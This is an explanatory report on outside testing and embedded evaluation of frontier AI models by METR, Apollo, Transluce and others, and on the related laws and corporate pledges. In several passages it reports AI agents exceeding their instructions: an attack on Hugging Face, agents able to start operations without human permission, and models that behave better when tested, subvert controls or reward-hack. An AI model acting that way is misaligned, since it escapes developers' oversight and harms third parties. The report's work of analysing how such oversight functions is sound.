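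In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter calling this a breach of Google's promises at Seoul (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers and the dates of their tests. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the AI Security Institute and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5.

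Google has a fair defence on timing, since the Seoul text set no deadline for publication. Its defence is weaker on the promise to explain how, if at all, governments were involved, because it avoided a direct question in April and confirmed the institute's role only in August, after the letter. Calling the release experimental is also a weak defence, because anyone could use the model for free. The parliamentarians' evidence is mostly about disclosure, and none of this shows that Google skipped the tests.

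Other companies also decided for themselves what their promises covered. Nolan notes that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because the company did not consider it a frontier model. xAI said in the Future of Life Institute's survey that it had commissioned no independent testing of its model for dangerous capabilities before release.

### What the law required

The European Union was the first of the Western jurisdictions discussed here to make outside evaluation part of a legal regime. Under its AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks since August 2025. They can show compliance by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

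A company that follows the code must have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, on top of its own tests, before it puts the model on the market. These evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. There are two exceptions:

- The company can show that the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already gone through the process. Among other things, the new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks.
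- The company has looked for qualified evaluators early on, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and has found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but the company runs the search and judges the candidates, so it could avoid the requirement by making a half-hearted search. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. The code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. None of the testing periods in the table clearly reaches that, though METR got its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before release.

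The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By the end of August there had been almost no enforcement, so it was too early to judge whether the duties work.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. From 2026, their developers would have had to hire a third-party auditor every year to check whether they were obeying the law, including its requirement to follow their own safety plans. They would also have had to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and let the state's attorney general see the full version. The audit would not necessarily have included testing the model. Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out large,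 expensive models regardless of how people used them.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by reporting that it used none. An earlier draft would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators took that out. (California passed further laws in September 2026.)

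The European code comes closest to requiring an outside test, while SB 53 requires developers to tell the public whether there was one. SB 53's requirement is weaker, but if it had been in force when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company would probably have had to describe the role of outside testers then, instead of five months later.

Britain has tried to increase the supply of evaluators. In a September 2025 plan, the government promised to set up a consortium and an £11 million innovation fund. The consortium would write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for firms that check AI systems, as steps towards professional certification. The plan did not require developers to hire these firms.

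In the Frontier Model Forum's account of its members' practice, outside assessments are also optional, and may supplement the internal assessment of either a model's capabilities or its safeguards. An outsider can also check a company's work without repeating it. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It asked outside experts to review the method because few organisations could run such experiments, and it recorded which of their recommendations it adopted. The shortage of capable organisations is a good argument for reviews in some cases, but the reviewer still depends on experiments that the developer ran.

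### From testing models to assessing companies

The disputes of 2025 all concerned models that had been released or soon would be. By 2026 developers were also using AI agents for much of their own engineering, often running on unreleased models. If such an agent sabotaged research or copied itself somewhere it shouldn't, the harm could start months before any pre-release test. The danger would also depend on how the company used and monitored its agents, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. SB 53 partly accounts for this by requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

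In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that periodically assessing a whole company made more sense than assessing one model at its public release, at least for the risk that AI systems act against their developers' wishes. A periodic assessment also avoids some of the pressure of a launch date.

METR tried the idea between 16 February and 16 March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw written reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. Anthropic also let a METR researcher spend weeks inside the company attacking the systems that monitor its agents, in a separate project that one of its employees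 had started.

METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR found that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. This was an improvement for METR over earlier contracts that had required it to submit some of its reports for approval.

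METR says it did not design the pilot to hold companies robustly to account. A company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information. Four companies stayed to the end, and readers can't tell whether a fifth began and left. Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR flagged some redactions, but only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It did not flag the removal of some interesting supporting details.

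METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected the pilot. That need led to the silent exit option and made METR slower to contest redactions. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out claims one can't defend is ordinary good practice. The lack of comparisons is a bigger loss, since a customer or regulator might most want to know which company had the worst monitoring.

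METR takes no payment for this work, so it didn't have the usual financial conflict of interest. It still depended on the companies, because any of them could refuse to take part next time. Public or philanthropic funding would not remove that dependence, but a legal right of access might. METR wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to assessors and the public.

### Whether companies act on the findings

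Access achieves little if companies ignore what evaluators find. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, looks for public evidence of whether companies act on these findings. Stephen Casper, who also co-wrote the paper against relying on black-box access, wrote it with three colleagues. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings. Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

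The researchers judged 179 findings to be significant risks. They found no specific and proportionate response to 154 of these (86%), such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% can include faults that companies quietly repaired, because a fix counted only if the company described it publicly and explicitly credited the finding, so the figure is not the share of warnings that companies ignored. The sample leaves out problems that evaluators reported privately and developers fixed before release, but it also leaves out damaging findings that developers kept evaluators from publishing. The figure shows that outsiders usually can't confirm that an evaluation changed anything. The researchers suggest formal procedures for response,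 verification and follow-up, modelled on those for food, drugs and transport. Requiring developers to answer each serious finding in writing would add fairly little work and would make the next such study much more informative.

### Who should require, assign and pay for evaluations

Anthropic has moved a long way towards supporting compulsory testing. In March 2024 it argued that company self-governance would not be enough and that frontier models needed a trusted third-party testing regime. It then supported several transparency measures, including SB 53 and the EU code. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it wrote that transparency alone was no longer enough, and called for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous releases. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, at companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1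 billion in AI research spending.

Each developer would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and ensure they had funding and access. The proposal goes well beyond SB 53 and would apply to Anthropic itself. But according to the published summary, each developer would still engage its own evaluator, an arrangement that Stein and colleagues would allow only for well-understood risks and standard procedures.

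The existing market gives some reason for concern. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that developers did 68% of them internally. The same few outside organisations appear across several companies' evaluations, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected channel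 for reporting interference.

This plan covers both how assessors are paid and how they are assigned, so an assessor who wrote a harsh report would not lose a client. But participation is voluntary, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the initial money, and a company that dislikes its assessor could stop contributing. The plan also requires that assessors have sufficient access, which a voluntary fund can't force a developer to provide. A law could require developers to pay into the fund and admit whichever assessor it sends. Lawmakers would then have to decide who controls the fund, since an assessor could come to depend on it much as METR depends on the companies' cooperation.

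## Evaluators inside the companies, September to December 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as the company's own staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge that day. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly this level of access.

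Altman's promise followed the news that autonomous AI systems at OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). More cases of AI agents going beyond their instructions emerged every week or two that autumn.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a technical reason to place evaluators inside the companies, which is that testing only the finished model comes too late for some of the worst dangers. Like METR, Apollo points to gaps in the company's own monitoring and to the dangers of internal use, where a model could corrupt the training of its successor. Apollo adds that a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. It also says the problem behind the Hugging Face incident arose much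 earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The argument is still strong for the risk that AI systems act against their developers. It is weaker for misuse by customers, because an evaluator can often test the finished product for that risk without working inside the company.

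### What the evaluators asked for

"Employee-like" access could mean many things. On 18 September more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), that tried to pin it down. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, Joy Buolamwini of *Gender Shades*, and several people from organisations that evaluate AI themselves. The letter sets five conditions:

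1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. No frontier company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes their pay depend on what they find.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company can redact only for a limited time, to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
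4. Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will survive an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators get the systems, data, tools and offices that senior staff use for similar risk assessments, and can talk to relevant employees one on one. Sensitive data about customers and other third parties is an exception.

The first condition allows a developer to pay its evaluator, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The third gives a developer a lot of discretion, because "intellectual property" could cover much of what a company knows about training its models.

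The signatories want conditions like these to become standard and enforceable. They cite AEF-1, the forum's standard of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, as an example, though the law doesn't require developers to accept its terms. METR, SecureBio and the non-profit research lab Transluce were early adopters. Evaluators can use AEF-1 to document the terms they worked under, which lets readers compare evaluations.

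### Two sets of terms

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Outsiders will therefore see the material and publish evidence and conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

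Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the other terms. The team has roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

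This is a big change from METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.1, which it published only six weeks earlier. For that evaluation, METR (2026) had access to the model through an interface for ten business days. It also had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors have separate assignments:

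- Apollo is investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. It will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR sets its own priorities within that run.
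- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended.
- Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting the internals of models, is helping to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo Research and Transluce have described their terms in the most detail. Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo did so in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in posts that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

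| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo | OpenAI with Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Subversion in training, testing and internal use | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and selected tests and records |
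| Redaction right | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Freedom to describe limits | Can say whether a redaction was justified | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Can report refused requests and the effect of restrictions |

Like METR, Transluce takes no payment for its assessment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices.

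Under the most unusual term, Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

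The confirmation requirement has a reasonable motive, since an employee may be wrong or know only part of the story. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a month. Apollo can publish this if it finds it in the records it has access to. Otherwise it needs OpenAI to confirm an embarrassing fact, and if OpenAI declines, readers may learn only that Apollo asked for confirmation and didn't get it. The engineer may also never speak up, knowing that the company will hear about the conversation in advance.

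### How the terms measure up

Anthropic's announced access terms come close to the letter's fifth condition, but OpenAI's do not. Transluce says its access at OpenAI is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce can request more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

The ranking is similar on the third condition, transparency. Anthropic's categories for redaction are narrower than OpenAI's right to ask for the removal of any non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious gap because embedding is supposed to reveal what happens before release. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there. This fits the letter's demand for unfiltered communication with the board, and lets a body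 with authority over the company see the unpublished results.

OpenAI does better on the second condition because it started with four organisations with different skills. Anthropic has three evaluators and may add more, but so far only METR is known to have employee-like access.

The first condition is harder to judge. METR and Transluce are unpaid non-profits that control their own reports. Goodfire fits less well, since its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz says looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that OpenAI wanted to buy is not an obvious choice as an arm's-length assessor. Goodfire's work could still be very useful for safety, even if it doesn't count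 as an independent assessment.

Neither company has published much that would satisfy the fourth condition, on retaliation. METR, which announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, is unlikely to run out of money if a developer dislikes a report. But either company could decline to invite an evaluator back. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Unlike those examiners, METR needs an invitation and has no legal power to make the company hand over a document or delay a model.

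### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on what embedding achieves is METR's 5 November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, progress could become too fast for anyone to manage the risks, so outsiders have a strong interest in an accurate figure.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They also saw staff surveys and performance data for unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding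 Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

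The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was more confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

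METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its top-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state those conclusions freely, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

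Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report. That right was much broader than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier, so the report doesn't show how the October terms work in practice.

Readers can see how METR's estimate changes with the method, and can discount it for relying on tasks with clear answers, but they can't weigh most of the evidence that persuaded METR. This matters more because, according to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Outside experts, who will not see the evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

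Anthropic's reason for the redactions is still serious. A description of exactly how a company uses AI to speed up its research could help its rivals do the same, which would worsen the danger METR was studying. Anthropic would also lose a commercial advantage, so it had both safety and business reasons to make the same redactions, and outsiders can't tell how much each one counted. One remedy would be to show the full evidence to a second evaluator or a government institute, which could confirm METR's reading without making the evidence public.

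Even so, METR's access let it see how much Anthropic's public risk report left out, which outside testing could not have shown. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. That wasn't false, but the private version, which METR read, was more specific. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

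In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also assessed part of that August report. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR probably would not have published this if it were just being polite to its host. AP (2026) reported the doubled pace the same day, and NPR found that the assessment had prompted calls for new regulation.

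### The critics and the dismissals

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly want embedding to go further. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Von Arx values interviews because employees point out what an outsider has missed. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.

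OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said it was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That may well be true, but deep access to a few selected places is different from what Altman promised, because an evaluator with employee-like access could follow a lead that nobody at the company had anticipated.

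Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks people should welcome the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and picked credible partners. He also says it plainly doesn't meet Altman's commitment, and notes that OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention that commitment. It is too early to say that OpenAI has abandoned the commitment. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, based on broader and deeper access, though they haven't settled the details.

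An opposite worry is that evaluators who spend months in an office, depend on their hosts' candour and hope to return may start to share their hosts' view of which risks are normal. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues makes the access valuable, but it also makes this more likely. Rotating staff and restricting moves between evaluator and developer would help, and OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. METR's willingness to publish the August discrepancy is mild evidence against capture so far, after less than three months.

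Evaluators also need the skills to use their access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, made this point about the Anthropic arrangement and said that repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. METR's team of two and a half people was small for a question about a whole company's research. Developers can also cite security concerns. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Giving evaluators company laptops on company premises reduces that risk.

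All of these arrangements depend on employees who are willing to talk, and a dispute at OpenAI may have made them less willing. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, published an open letter on 8 October denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch and CNBC reports, they wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that used to be an integral part of the job.

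ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three safety researchers OpenAI fired accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. OpenAI said that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The researchers had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

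The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and embedding requires some confidentiality rules. But an OpenAI employee considering talking to an assessor this winter will know that three colleagues lost their jobs over alleged contact with an outside safety group. Clear written permission to speak to embedded assessors would do a lot to reassure employees. The approved list gives that permission to the people on it, but probably makes everyone else more cautious.

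### The White House deadline

Public rules so far require much less than the evaluators' letter calls for. On 29 September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". OpenAI presents its November programme as a way to keep this pledge, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible.

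On 3 December the White House added deadlines, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

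The words "auditors or evaluators" also leave a company a wide choice. It could hire a firm to check whether staff followed the company's own procedures, and that firm might never test a model. Or it could bring in a team like METR's, with laptops, interviews and a right to publish. The pledge, as Anthropic describes it, would allow either. It would also allow a contract that let the company redact most of the evidence.
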